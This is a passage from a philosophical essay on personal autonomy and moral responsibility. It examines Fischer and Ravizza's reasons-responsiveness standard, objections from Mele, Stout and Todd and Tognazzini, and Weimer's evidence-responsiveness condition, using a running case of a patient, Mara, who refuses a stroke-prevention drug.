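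The broad description is often accurate. People wonder whether they want the right things and regret having wanted the wrong ones, which makes sense only if they are trying to do more than satisfy the values they already have. A false value can frustrate that aim, so Killmister's own view gives her a reason to count holding one as a loss of autonomy. But some people, perhaps including JoJo, may have no such aim. The parity argument works only for people who care whether their values are sound. For others, Killmister's distinction stands, and Knutzen has to rely instead on the argument from responsibility.

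### Why autonomy deserves promotion and respect

In his third argument, Knutzen returns to his demand that a definition explain why autonomy deserves both promotion and respect. He adds the premise that formal conditions explain neither well, whereas a capacity to recognise reasons explains both.

On the promotion of autonomy, Knutzen challenges formal theorists who accept that autonomy requires worthwhile options but describe its internal side in purely procedural terms. He asks why, if it matters that people have good options, it would not also matter that they can tell which options are good. A formal theorist can avoid this difficulty by denying that autonomy requires valuable options, as Christman once did, and can still favour teaching people good judgement for other reasons. Knutzen claims only that formal theorists have yet to show why the properties they pick out are worth promoting.

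On respect, Knutzen describes an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who will die without a blood transfusion but would certainly refuse one. There are powerful reasons to honour her wishes, but they would be weaker if she had only been casually interested in the religion for a couple of weeks, or if someone had brainwashed her into it. Her wish is the same in each case, so the difference must lie in how it is connected to her, and Knutzen concedes that formal accounts can explain this. He denies that they can explain the general presumption against interfering with foolish choices, which he thinks requires the strong kind of responsibility. This half of the argument and the first argument therefore both fail if strong responsibility does not require the capacity to recognise reasons.

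The Witness is also a harder case for Knutzen than he allows. If her belief that God forbids transfusions is false, she may be no more able to discover this than Mara in version B is to discover that the tracing is genuine. Yet many people would give the Witness's refusal more weight than Mara's. Knutzen can reply that the Witness may be fully able to appreciate the value of her life and her family, and that her convictions do not remove this general capacity. Even so, much of the weight people give her refusal seems to come from how deeply she holds those convictions. In his dissertation Knutzen makes authenticity secondary to the capacity to track what matters, but this example suggests that the two are closer to equal, at least as sources of respect.

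### Right rule in place of self-rule

Philip Pettit and Michael Smith drew a more radical conclusion from the weaknesses of formal accounts, recommending in papers from the 1990s that the ideal of autonomy be replaced with orthonomy, or right rule (from the Greek *orthos*, "correct"). O'Shea explains that orthonomy has a narrow and a broad form. In the narrow form, a person's desires follow her own conclusions about what to do, and each desire is as strong as the value she places on its object. In version C, Mara's dread keeps her from meeting even this standard. The broad form adds that her conclusions must themselves be sensitive to the reasons there are. In version B, her desires follow her conclusions, so she falls short only of the broad form.

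Pettit and Smith object to Frankfurt that a higher-order desire has no special authority, since it may be a hang-up or the product of conditioning. O'Shea describes someone who wants to be moved by a desire to become a missionary. That wish could come from a whim, muddled thinking or pressure from a religious community. If he brings his other desires into line with it, he achieves a kind of internal harmony, but he could have achieved this equally well by dropping the wish.

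O'Shea accepts the complaint but makes the capacity for orthonomy, or good government, a condition of autonomy instead of replacing autonomy with orthonomy. On this proposal, a person who cannot respond to reasons can act only on the desires she happens to have, and someone at the mercy of her desires does not govern herself. The ability to respond to reasons would give her a basis for deciding which desires to follow.

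O'Shea discusses autonomy as an ideal of character, which affects how demanding it can be. Christman objects that a requirement to reason correctly by objective criteria would disqualify everyone some of the time. O'Shea answers that an ideal may be hard to reach so long as some people can reach or approach it. This answer is reasonable for an ideal that guides schools or a person's own efforts to improve, but it does not help Mara's cardiologist, who needs a standard that ordinary patients can meet.

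### Whether an external standard leaves any self in self-government

Apart from the familiar fear that such ideals license coercion, the most serious objection to O'Shea's proposal is that it leaves out the self. Christman allows only minimal, internal requirements of rationality, such as consistency among a person's beliefs and desires. He argues that if autonomy demanded more, it would no longer match the idea of self-government that gives it its appeal. O'Shea illustrates the worry with Richard Arneson's example of a father who tries to help his son walk on his own, but in a way that guarantees the boy is not walking on his own. Similarly, if good reasons determine what Mara does, Mara herself may seem to contribute nothing.

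One possible reply is that a person's reasons come from her own attitudes. If Mara's attitudes gave her a reason to take the drug, following that reason would be a form of self-rule. O'Shea thinks this reply defeats itself, because orthonomy was attractive for its ability to correct people, and a standard that depends on what a person happens to value is too weak to do that.

O'Shea prefers to reply that although reasons have an authority independent of the person, the ability to recognise them is part of her. If Mara reads the leaflet and concludes that the drug is worth taking, the figures have not taken control of her, because she did the reading and weighing herself. Nor has she submitted to anybody, since the number of strokes in a thousand patients is not another person's will. This seems right, and it also shows what is wrong with comparing reasons to the father who does part of the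 walking for his son, since Mara does all of her own thinking.

O'Shea also argues that Christman's own account includes an external standard. Christman's autonomous person must not deliberate with manifestly inconsistent beliefs or desires, but somebody might reject consistency as a norm. Freyenhagen argues more generally in *Autonomy's Substance* that any ability to reflect critically has a built-in standard that a person can fall short of, so even supposedly neutral accounts rely on norms. That is true, but it proves less than O'Shea needs, because a test of consistency compares Mara's beliefs only with one another. Christman could accept this test and still object to one that compares her beliefs with the state of her heart.

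O'Shea raises a further difficulty, drawn from the poet and philosopher Friedrich Schiller, who warned against reason ruling over feeling like a monarch and against feeling ruling over reason like a mob. Suppose Mara in version C starts forcing down a tablet every morning and her dread never lessens. She is doing what she has reason to do, but O'Shea thinks that a person so divided governs herself only in a limited way, and that full autonomy would require reshaping her feelings until it was easier to act on her reasons. This is an attractive ideal, but it would be perverse to make it a minimum requirement, because Mara's fear of the drug gives her cardiologist no less reason to respect her decision to take it.

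The missing-self objection defeats the view that responding to good reasons is sufficient for autonomy, however a person came to respond to them, though Mele's brainwashed man had already made that view implausible. It also defeats the view that only correct choices are autonomous. But it refutes none of Knutzen's premises, because his arguments concern only what is necessary for autonomy. Smith and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord later point out in *Desires... and Beliefs... of One's Own* that the desires and beliefs that happen to be a person's own may not be the ones she needs to be autonomous. They conclude that an account of autonomous action should not focus on which ones are her own. That conclusion goes too far if Mele's example is sound, but one can accept their distinction and require both ownership and competence.

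### Whether Othello could be accountable without the capacity

The Othello objection threatens the argument from responsibility more directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal autonomy holds that the murder is Othello's own act and that he is accountable for it, and would be even if jealousy, stubbornness, vanity or a hot temper had left him unable to respond to the reasons against it. If that is right, Knutzen's third premise looks false, because Othello would be responsible in a strong sense without the capacity to recognise reasons.

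The entry argues that only an incompatibilist could excuse this Othello. The excuse would have to be that forces beyond his control produced his character, and his character determined his choice. But if determinism is true, everyone has that excuse, including people who respond well to reasons.

Wolf and Knutzen can excuse Othello without excusing everyone whose character has causes, because their excuse rests on his lacking an ability. In the play, Desdemona's attendant Emilia works out what has happened once Othello mentions the handkerchief that he took as proof of the supposed affair. If determinism is true, it is true of Emilia as well, yet the evidence changes her mind and, in the imagined version, could never change his. A compatibilist can treat that difference as the one that matters when deciding whom to excuse.

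Othello still seems accountable, perhaps partly because the imagined version of him is hard to keep in mind. Shakespeare's Othello is an experienced commander who could have questioned Cassio, his supposed rival, but didn't. If a brain disease had made him unable to respond to any evidence, most people would probably excuse him. A defender of the entry can reply that a disease is not part of his character, while vanity and a hot temper are. The dispute is then about whether an inability excuses a person when it comes from his own character. Reactions to JoJo suggest that it partly excuses him, since the students in Faraci and Shoemaker's survey blamed JoJo less when they learned about his childhood but still blamed him. The third premise may therefore be too strong as a claim about blame, because people without the capacity may still deserve some.

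Knutzen's strong responsibility also includes a claim against interference. Othello's murder of Desdemona cannot test this part of the account, because the murder harms someone else. Suppose instead that he spares her, gives up his command and seeks death in a hopeless battle, because he believes in a betrayal that never happened. This choice is as much his own as the murder was, but it threatens only him. A friend who knew the truth would surely be justified in holding him back. Othello would be like Mill's man who starts to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe, except that a shouted warning would not stop him.

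The objection therefore defeats any theory that makes the capacity to recognise reasons a condition of authoring one's acts. It also weakens the claim that blame requires this capacity. It does not weaken the claim that protection from interference requires it, which is all that Knutzen's argument about respect needs. The parity argument also survives, because its premises are about the effects of ignorance rather than about blame. Othello's case leaves it unclear how responsive to reasons a person must be. In the play, Othello demands proof of the affair before he acts, then accepts a handkerchief as proof. Evidence has some influence on him, so whether he has the capacity depends on how much influence the standard requires.

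## How Fischer and Ravizza measure responsiveness to reasons

Fischer and Ravizza have worked out a detailed standard for how much reasons must influence a person for that person to be morally responsible. Whether it also suits autonomy is a separate question. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) place this standard between one they find too strong and one they find too weak.

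### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza hold Joe responsible for pushing the child off the pier even though Max's device left him no alternative, so they need a kind of control that doesn't require alternatives, which they call guidance control. A person has guidance control over an action when it comes from her own mechanism and that mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism is the process that actually leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible urge. Joe acted on ordinary deliberation. If the device had gone off, a different mechanism would have produced the push, so what the device would have done is not evidence of how responsive Joe's deliberation was to reasons.

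The requirement that the mechanism be the person's own fills a gap in the Reason View. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) lists three conditions for meeting this requirement. The person must see that her choices have effects in the world, accept that other people may fairly resent or praise her for them, and base this view of herself on evidence. Most people come to meet these conditions as they grow up. Fischer has considered dropping the second, because a philosopher who sincerely thinks that nobody deserves praise or blame would otherwise escape responsibility by thinking so.

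In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) apply the requirement to Judith, a peaceful woman who hits a friend after scientists secretly implant in her a strong desire to be violent. Fischer and Ravizza think she is not responsible, even though she could have resisted for a good enough reason, because she has not taken responsibility for the mechanism that produced the blow. She might do so later. Mele's brainwashed man would likewise have to make his restored sensitivity his own before he deserved any credit for his good deeds. A thorough brainwasher could also give the man the right beliefs about himself, so much depends on the condition about evidence.

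### Strong, weak and moderate responsiveness

Fischer and Ravizza test whether a mechanism responds to reasons by imagining situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates but the person has sufficient reason to do something else. They ask whether she would recognise that reason, choose accordingly and carry out the choice. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the capacity to choose and act on them.

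A mechanism is strongly responsive if the person would recognise and act on any sufficient reason to do otherwise. Stout, in *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, shows why this is too strict a requirement for responsibility. A shoplifter knows that stealing is wrong and could resist his desire to steal, but he steals anyway. He recognised a sufficient reason and did not act on it, so his mechanism is not strongly responsive. If responsibility required strong responsiveness, weakness of will would always be an excuse.

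A mechanism is weakly responsive if there is at least one possible situation in which the person would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it. This standard rightly counts the weak-willed shoplifter as responsible, but it also counts people who are badly out of touch with reasons. Stout imagines another shoplifter who would see a reason not to steal, and hold back, only if an angsty teenager were reading Charles Bukowski's novel *Ham on Rye* in the café next door. This odd sensitivity hardly gives him control over his stealing. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns.

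Fischer and Ravizza's solution is to set a stricter requirement for recognizing reasons than for reacting to them. According to Todd and Tognazzini's *A Problem for Guidance Control* (2008), their definition counts a mechanism as moderately responsive if it meets two conditions.

1. It is regularly receptive. There are possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates, the person has sufficient reason to do otherwise, and she recognises it. These situations form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons are moral ones.
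2. It is weakly reactive. In at least one possible situation where the same kind of mechanism operates, she recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason.

Todd and Tognazzini illustrate the pattern with a concert ticket. A buyer pays $50 and would have recognised $5 million as too much. If she would have seen nothing wrong with $6 million, she does not understand why $5 million is too much. Fischer and Ravizza imagine an interviewer who asks her about actual and hypothetical cases, takes her values and beliefs into account, and looks for a pattern that an outsider could understand. The pattern must also be at least minimally grounded in reality, so a consistent fantasy is not enough. The interview is a thought experiment, and a real conversation would show what she would recognise much less precisely.

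Fischer and Ravizza require a pattern in the reasons a mechanism recognises, but not in the reasons it reacts to, because they hold that "reactivity is all of a piece". Recognising one reason is weak evidence that a person can recognise another. But they think that acting on a recognised reason takes the same executive power whatever the reason is, so a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any.

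### Interviewing Mara

Suppose that in version A, Mara counts a major bleed as two and a half times as bad as a stroke. The 12 bleeds the drug causes are then as bad as 30 strokes, which is more than the 25 it prevents, so she refuses. The interviewer could ask what she would do if the drug prevented 35 strokes, or 45. By her own weighting she should accept in both cases, and it would be baffling if she accepted at 35 and refused at 45.

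In version B, the interviewer can follow Mara's answers once he knows that she believes the tracing is a fake. She may agree that anyone who really had atrial fibrillation should consider the drug. But her answers are not grounded in reality, because she would dismiss a repeat tracing or a third opinion as part of the same fraud. In version C, all her answers are sensible, but it is unclear whether any reason would lead her to overcome her dread.

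| Version | Recognition of reasons | Reaction to reasons | Moderate standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: she prefers the stroke risk | Understandable and realistic | She would take the drug if the figures were better | Met |
| B: she thinks the tracing is a fake | Understandable, but not grounded in reality about her heart | She would act on a reason if she recognised it | Not met, if the mechanism is her reasoning about her heart |
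| C: dread stops her | Understandable and realistic | She would take the drug for some sufficient reason, unless the dread is irresistible | Met, unless the dread is irresistible |

### The man who would leave home only for a fire

An example from Mele shows why the result for version C seems too lenient. Fred's agoraphobia is so powerful that he has not left his house in ten years, even for his daughter's wedding. But he is even more afraid of fire. If the house had been burning that day, he would have left it and gone to the wedding. Fred therefore meets the moderate standard, yet it seems harsh to hold him responsible for staying at home.

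Fischer and Ravizza replied in 2000 that Fred is responsible but not to blame. On their view, a responsible person is a candidate for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and whether anyone ought to resent him is a further question. They also wanted to distinguish Fred from a man with a truly irresistible urge and from a man whose brain someone else controls. Those differences are real, but their standard groups Fred with a father who skips the wedding to watch football, and those two also differ greatly. The fire example doesn't support the claim that if someone can react to one reason to do otherwise, he can react to any such reason. It shows that a greater fear can overcome a lesser one, which is poor evidence that Fred could have gone out for his daughter's sake.

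By 2006 Fischer was willing to accept Mele's suggestion of a stronger reactivity condition. He described "spheres of responsiveness", in which a reaction in an outer sphere might not be enough for responsibility, but he did not try to say where the borders lie. He added that reactivity could still be all of a piece, since a person who can react to any reason may find it very difficult to do so in a particular context. That claim is compatible with the stronger condition, but it no longer serves its original purpose, which was to let a single reaction in any situation prove that the person had enough control in the actual one.

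Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, propose measuring how difficult it is for someone to act on a sufficient reason by how far the nearest possible situation in which they do so differs from the actual one. Suppose two friends fail to collect you from the airport, one because she is depressed and cannot get off the couch, the other, Thomas, because a favourite film is on television. Either would have gone out to escape a fire or to win a million dollars, but for Thomas a slightly duller programme would have been enough. He is therefore more reactive than the depressed friend and more to blame. Coates and Swenson think that receptivity comes in degrees too. A 14-year-old robber may be just as ready as a 37-year-old to hold back if she notices a security camera, but she is likely to have a poorer grasp of the moral reasons against robbery.

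Treating responsiveness as a matter of degree is better than relying on a single reaction, but the nearness of a situation is a doubtful way to measure it. If Fred lived in a town prone to wildfires, a situation in which he fled his house would be nearer to the actual one, but his agoraphobia would be just as bad. The strength of the reason he needs to leave is a better guide. By that measure, Mara in version C has a good deal of control if a plea from her daughter would get her to take the tablet, and very little if only a threat to her life would. Her daughter's company at breakfast is harder to place, because it might help her take the tablet without giving her any new reason to.

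### Which process counts as the mechanism

Whether Mara passes in version B depends on which mechanism the interviewer holds fixed. If it is her reasoning about her heart, she fails, because no evidence affects it. If it is the ordinary deliberation she also uses to manage her money and choose her friends, she passes, because she recognises plenty of reasons in a sensible pattern. Othello raises the same difficulty. He believes Emilia when she explains about the handkerchief soon after the murder, so his deliberation was open to the truth by then, but the jealous deliberation that led to the murder may not have been.

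Fischer and Ravizza concede, "We do not have a well worked-out theory of mechanism individuation." They rely on divisions that seem natural and invite readers to check that they apply them consistently. A theory is hard to give because if the mechanism included the exact state of Mara's brain, she could never recognise a new reason while using the same mechanism, since doing so would change her brain. But if the mechanism were her deliberation in general, it would include abilities that had no influence on her refusal.

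The cases of Judith and Fred show how much judgement the natural divisions require. Both could have resisted for a drastic enough reason, but Fischer and Ravizza hold only Fred responsible, because we can suppose that his phobia developed in a way that makes the mechanism his. They admit that the distinction is subtle.

Todd and Tognazzini raise a problem that remains even when everyone agrees about the mechanism. Tony slaps someone to amuse a friend. He can recognise anyone's pain as a reason not to slap them, except his victim's. If his pattern of recognition is understandable, Fischer and Ravizza must hold him responsible for the slap, although he could not have recognised the reason against it. If the pattern is not understandable, they must excuse him even when he slaps Jessica, whose pain he does recognise as a reason. Neither result is acceptable. Mara in version B may be a more ordinary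 case of the same kind, since she reasons well about everything except one tracing.

Fischer and Ravizza could reply that receptivity, like reactivity, is general, so that anyone who can recognise one reason can recognise any other. But people plainly have blind spots. They could instead limit the claim to reasons of the same type. Tony would then be impossible, but one could still imagine a man who is blind to pain as a whole class of reasons, in a situation where pain is the only reason against what he does. Todd and Tognazzini therefore prefer to add a requirement that there be a possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the same reason is present and the person recognises it.

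In version B, this requirement correctly focuses on whether evidence about Mara's heart can change her mind. But because it requires only one situation in which the evidence would do so, it again allows strange patterns. Mara would meet it even if she would accept the tracing only when the technician wore a green tie. A better requirement would be an understandable pattern in how she recognises this particular kind of reason, as well as in how she recognises reasons generally.

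### Stout's argument from autism

Stout finds a similar gap between general and particular receptivity in autism. He draws on experiments suggesting that autistic people often have trouble imagining a situation that differs from reality, but can reason from it once someone describes it to them. In a study by Peterson and Bowler, some autistic participants correctly said what would have happened if a given event had not occurred. Only 44 per cent of these also passed a test that required them to work out another person's false belief for themselves, against 76 per cent in a comparison group. Autistic children did better in a later experiment when Grant, Riggs and Boucher stated the false belief outright.

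In Stout's example, Adam, who is autistic, knows that hurting people is wrong and that asking after their families is polite. He asks a friend whether her brother is well, although he knows that the brother is in prison. He cannot imagine himself in her position, so he cannot see that the question will hurt her. Stout thinks that Adam is not responsible for hurting her, even though his deliberation is regularly receptive to moral reasons and weakly reactive to them.

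Stout seems right to excuse Adam, but the excuse may be ignorance rather than a lack of control. Fischer and Ravizza treat knowledge as a separate condition of responsibility, and Adam did not know that his question would hurt, much as a foreigner may not know that a remark is rude. The example better shows that finding a reason unaided is different from recognising it when someone states it. If the friend told Adam that talk of her brother upset her, he would presumably stop. Mara's cardiologist has told her the reasons for taking the drug, so the ability to find them unaided matters less in her case. The experimental results are also for groups, so they cannot settle what a particular autistic person can recognise.

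Stout's other argument, about reactivity, draws on a distinction some psychologists make between acting on a plan, which requires a mental model of the situation, and acting on a habit or rule that past rewards have strengthened. Stout suggests that autistic people rely more heavily on habits and rules. Such a person might react dependably to reasons that fall under a familiar rule, but be unable to make a plan from other reasons that he recognises. His reacting to some reasons would then not show that he could react to others. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that planning and habit are separate mechanisms, only one of which is responsive. Stout answers that the two interact closely in producing decisions, so the evidence gives no basis for treating them as separate.

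This argument is stronger than the one about Adam, and it does not depend on autism. Many people can act on a judgement when they have a routine to follow, but fail when they have to organise something new. Mara might take a daily tablet for years but never manage a drug that required regular blood tests.

Stout concludes that Fischer and Ravizza would have to require both receptivity to the actual reasons and a regular pattern of reaction, which he thinks would return them to the strong standard. That does not follow, because a regular pattern, unlike the strong standard, allows some lapses. For example, a shoplifter who resists temptation nine times out of ten can still be responsible for the one theft.

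### Whole agents and actual causes

McKenna has defended a theory that attributes responsiveness to the agent instead of the mechanism. This avoids having to decide whether Mara's reasoning about her heart is a mechanism of its own. But Joe's case is a problem for the theory. With Max's device in his brain, he would push the child whatever reasons he had not to, so as a whole agent he seems unresponsive. A defender of the agent-based approach can use the reply that helped Wolf. Because Max never interferes, Joe can still be responsive with the device in his brain, just as a glass packed in foam can still be fragile.

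Another reason to keep mechanisms is that, as Fischer told 3:AM, a person's capacity to respond to reasons is not enough, because the behaviour must also come from a responsive mechanism. If a hypnotist made Mara refuse the drug, her excellent general judgement would be irrelevant. Agent-based theorists therefore have to add that she was using her capacity when she refused. They then have to explain what counts as using it, which is nearly as hard as identifying the mechanism.

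In *Causation and Free Will*, Carolina Sartorio argues that freedom depends only on the actual causes of an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) lists her with Fischer and Ravizza among those who deny that responsibility requires the freedom to do otherwise. But she does not define responsiveness by what people would do in other possible situations. Her main idea is that the absence of a reason can be one of an act's causes. In version A, Mara refuses partly because the drug does not prevent more strokes than it does, while in version B the absence of further evidence plays no part in her refusal.

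This explains Joe's case neatly. If he pushed the child partly because nobody was watching, the absence of a witness helped cause the push, even though a witness would only have led Max to use the device. But it is hard to tell whether an absence was a cause without asking what would have happened otherwise, so anyone who applied Sartorio's theory to a patient would probably have to ask many of Fischer and Ravizza's questions.

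In *Actual Control*, Heering (2020) also rejects the idea that responding to a reason consists in tracking it across possible situations. He argues that a person responds to a reason when it explains her action in the right way. The explanation must be unified, which excludes cases where the reason and the action coincide but have independent explanations. Suppose Mara in version C has been prescribed the drug and is due for an operation, so she has good reason to skip a tablet that day. If she skips it out of dread, she does what she has reason to do, but she is not responding to that reason.

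Heering's proposal is plausible when someone does respond to a reason. But Mara's cardiologist more often needs to know whether a patient who did not respond to a reason was able to, and asking what the patient would have done if the reasons had been different still helps to answer that.

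## From moral responsibility to personal autonomy

Fischer and Ravizza's standard is about who deserves praise and blame, but Mara's cardiologist needs to know whether Mara governs herself when she refuses the drug. In a chapter of O'Connor and Sandis's *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action* (2010), Fischer observes that philosophers have developed similar theories of responsibility and autonomy, and met similar objections, with surprisingly little contact between the two debates. He thinks a person does something autonomously only if she is morally responsible for it, but that she can be responsible without being autonomous. In his view, an autonomous person must also be "guided internally", or listen to her own voice, though he admits that these are metaphors.

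### Weakness of will and the deferential housewife

Fischer uses weakness of will to make the metaphors more precise. Frankfurt's 1971 theory of the freedom that responsibility requires does not require a person to have grounds for wanting one desire to move her rather than another. Watson, Eleonore Stump and others thought that a free person must also act in line with what she takes to be defensible. Fischer calls such theories "value-added" and argues that they are wrong about responsibility, because people freely do things they think they shouldn't. Stout's shoplifter, for example, steals against his own judgement and is still responsible for the theft.

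The same theories may still be right about autonomy. If a person's values are her true self, she governs herself only when she acts on them, so the shoplifter, who does not act on hers, does not govern herself. Fischer thinks Frankfurt and others gradually shifted from writing about moral responsibility to writing about autonomy without noticing.

This is a plausible account of what goes wrong when someone gives in to temptation, but a poor guide to when other people must respect a choice. Nearly everyone sometimes drinks or spends more than she thinks she should. If every lapse removed her protection from interference, her friends would be free to take the third glass of wine out of her hand. The protection has to depend on a capacity, and a drinker who could have stopped has that capacity even though she failed to use it. Fischer's condition therefore misses the important question about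 version C, which is whether Mara could overcome her dread if she tried. She acts against her own judgement in either case.

Fischer also doubts that acting on one's values is sufficient for autonomy. His example is a deferential housewife, a character Knutzen traces to the philosopher Thomas Hill. She wears what her husband likes, entertains the guests he chooses, has few interests of her own, and is proud of serving him. She acts on her values when she defers to him, and Fischer leaves open whether she is autonomous. But he would not confidently call her autonomous if she stood up for herself while believing she ought to defer, so he still regards acting on one's values as necessary.

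That last judgement is questionable. Suppose she refuses to cook for her husband's guests because she is exhausted, and feels guilty about it afterwards. Her exhaustion is a good reason to refuse, although by her own values she should ignore it. Someone who thinks autonomy depends on responding to real reasons could say that she begins to govern herself when she refuses.

Knutzen offers a better way to assess the housewife by distinguishing degrees of mental independence. At the lowest degree, a person acts on reasons as she sees them, and the housewife may do that if she can explain why she defers. At the next, a person acts on the reasons her evidence supports. Knutzen thinks the housewife would not normally reach this degree, because the evidence would not support deferring to a husband just because he is her husband. At the highest degree, a person acts on the reasons there actually are,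 which would protect her even from misleading evidence like that given to the wife in Benson's version of *Gaslight*. To find out how independent the housewife is, we would have to ask whether anything she learned could change her mind about deferring.

### Keeping control of a decision already made

Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, argues that a person must keep control of her desires and values after acquiring them. He starts from Mele's case of Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to become a heroin addict to study addiction at first hand. Later she realises that the experiment is more dangerous than she expected and judges that she should stop, but by then she can't. Her desire for heroin is no longer autonomous, although she developed it autonomously.

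Weimer adds Beth, who has made the same experiment. Beth has exceptional willpower and access to good treatment, so she could give up heroin if she decided to. But the drug keeps her from ever asking whether she should, and if she did ask, it would lead her to the irrational conclusion that everything was under control. She is as stuck as Alice, who can form the right judgement but can't act on it.

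Weimer later gave a fuller account of the ability that Beth lacks, calling it evidence-responsiveness. In his main example, Barbara experiments with a drug called Pluzu, expecting her husband to take over more of the housework and childcare. She often reflects on her decision and always reaffirms it. Meanwhile, her husband has started using Pluzu too, and nobody is looking after the children properly. Barbara perceives the signs of this but does not form the beliefs they would normally prompt, so the signs play no part in her reflections.

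Barbara's choice meets the conditions of most formal accounts. She endorses her desire for the drug and nobody manipulated her into it. She also passes Christman's test, because she would not disown the desire if she considered how she acquired it. Unlike McKenna's Tal, who would have put the bottle down if he had seen the right label, Barbara already has the equivalent information.

Weimer compares Barbara with a second Barbara, who notices what is happening to her family, thinks it over and carries on. The second Barbara makes the same decision and is more to blame for it. But Weimer thinks she has a kind of control over this part of her life that the first Barbara lacks, and that interfering with her for her own good would be harder to justify. This seems right, and it means a person can be evidence-responsive and still choose badly.

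People can be evidence-responsive without being able to drop their values at will. Martin Luther supposedly told the Diet of Worms, the assembly that tried him for heresy, that he could do no other, yet his convictions were still his own. Weimer imagines that the evening before, Luther received reliable evidence that a rebellious translator had inserted the biblical passages he relied on. If Luther had been unable to take in this evidence, we might begin to doubt that he was governing himself.

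### Evidence that calls for a second look

Weimer built his condition from one that Arneson proposed in 1994. On Arneson's view, an autonomous person chooses a plan of life through critical reflection and remains disposed to review it if disturbing or unanticipated evidence indicates a need to. She decides for herself how much counterevidence would trigger a review, but she must also be disposed to revisit that decision if surprising evidence calls it into question. A person who never meets such evidence can satisfy the condition without ever having second thoughts.

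Weimer corrects the condition by applying it to particular desires and values as well as to whole lives, requiring the review to be rational, and adding that the person must be able to act on its result. He also removes people's freedom to choose what triggers a review. Suppose Alice has decided to reconsider only if her husband asks her to, and she then learns that the experiment is unexpectedly dangerous. Arneson's view may not require her to be able to respond to this danger, because learning of it gives her no information about her husband's judgement. Arneson could reply that a competent husband would see the danger and ask her to reconsider, but he would then be conceding that the danger itself calls for a review, whatever Alice decided beforehand.

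In *Autonomy, Experience, and Reflection*, Blöser, Schöpf and Willaschek (2010) reached a similar condition independently of this argument, holding that autonomy requires the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and values in the light of new experiences. *Updating our selves* (Niker, Reiner and Felsen, 2015) retells their example of Pat, a loving grandfather of seventy who is convinced that children can flourish only if their parents are married. His son's children are flourishing in a safe and supportive home although their parents are unmarried, but Pat does not reconsider. His values are consistent with one another, and he came by them without manipulation, so neither Frankfurt's test nor a test of their history reveals a problem.

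Niker and colleagues set out the reflection that Pat fails to engage in, drawing mainly on the original account:

1. He recognises that an experience is new, in that his existing attitudes would not have led him to expect it.
2. He treats it as relevant to one of those attitudes.
3. He reconsiders whether the attitude is adequate.
4. He keeps the attitude, abandons it, or changes how much weight he gives it.

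On the original account, an experience is relevant to a value if it confirms or disconfirms an expectation that the value implies. Weimer finds this too broad, because confirming an expectation gives no reason to reconsider the value. Pat need not rethink marriage whenever he meets a happy married couple. The account is also too narrow, because evidence can give someone reason to reconsider a value without disconfirming any expectation. If Mara learned that her daughter was pregnant, none of her beliefs about strokes and bleeds would turn out false, but she might have good reason to ask again how much she minded each. Weimer also wants to allow for responses other than keeping or abandoning a value, such as caring about something less, whereas his own earlier condition asked only whether a person could shed an attitude.

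Another correction is to replace "experience" with "evidence", which Niker, Felsen and colleagues prefer in *Autonomy, Evidence-Responsiveness, and the Ethics of Influence* because it includes what people learn from the testimony of others. Mara's case shows why testimony should count. She can't perceive a stroke risk of 3.7 per cent a year, so nearly all her evidence about the drug comes from other people.

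Pat's case is less clear than Barbara's, because we don't know whether he is unable to reconsider or merely disinclined to. Weimer requires both the ability and the disposition. That is reasonable for full autonomy, since an ability a person never thinks of using gives her little control. But if Pat would reconsider when his son asked him to, it would be harsh to deny that he governs himself in this matter. The ability seems to matter more than the disposition for a person's claim to respect.

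### Three changes to Fischer and Ravizza's standard

Weimer considered building his condition on Fischer and Ravizza's theory instead of Arneson's, and concluded that the theory would need three changes.

The first change is to what the reasons are for. Fischer and Ravizza ask about reasons not to perform a particular act, which makes sense when the question is who deserves blame for a theft. Autonomy involves a more general ability to respond to reasons to change all or part of one's course in life. Mara's refusal is a standing decision, so a single missed tablet matters less than whether she can reconsider the decision when something changes.

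Weimer also counts only reasons that are available and unanticipated, whereas Fischer and Ravizza's imagined interviewer can ask about any sufficient reason. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew what the Sirens' song would make him want. Hearing the song gave him no reason to reconsider, since he had made the plan with the song in mind. Similarly, Mara in version A has already weighed the 25 strokes against the 12 bleeds. She is no less autonomous if she dismisses the figures when her cardiologist repeats them, but she would be less autonomous if she dismissed a new trial or a minor stroke.

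The word "unanticipated" needs qualifying, because in version B Mara expects the clinic to produce more tracings and has decided in advance that they will be fakes. If anticipating evidence were enough to excuse someone from reconsidering, the most closed-minded people would meet the condition most easily. The exemption should cover only evidence that a person has already weighed rationally. Odysseus had good grounds for predicting that the song would mislead him, but Mara has none for thinking that every future tracing will be false. Weimer is also open to exempting evidence that a person should have considered when she first decided but did not. That seems a mistake, since her earlier carelessness about a danger would then excuse her from responding to it now.

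Weimer suggests that autonomy requires a minimally adequate overall ability to acquire information, so a blind person can qualify by learning in other ways. Lacking evidence does not count against people if nobody could expect them to have it. This is more lenient than Knutzen's view of people like King George, whose staff feed him false reports. Knutzen thinks that George's beliefs are autonomous because they fit his evidence, but that they leave him only partly autonomous overall because they lead him away from what he has reason to do. The two views are compatible if Weimer's is about whether George can still correct his mistakes and Knutzen's is about how well his actions match what he has reason to do.

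The third change is to reactivity. Weimer accepts that a single possible reaction, which is all Fischer and Ravizza require, may be enough for responsibility. But he thinks an autonomous person must be able to change something in her life when she recognises that she should. Otherwise, like Alice, she is the victim of her own desire.

This changes the result for version C. Mara passes the moderate standard unless her dread is irresistible, but whether she passes Weimer's also depends on whether she can act on the reasons she has recognised.

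| What would get Mara to take the tablet | Moderate standard | Weimer's condition |
|---|---|---|
| An effort she could make, or help she could arrange | Met | Met |
| Only an emergency far graver than her present stroke risk | Met | Not met |
| Nothing | Not met | Not met |

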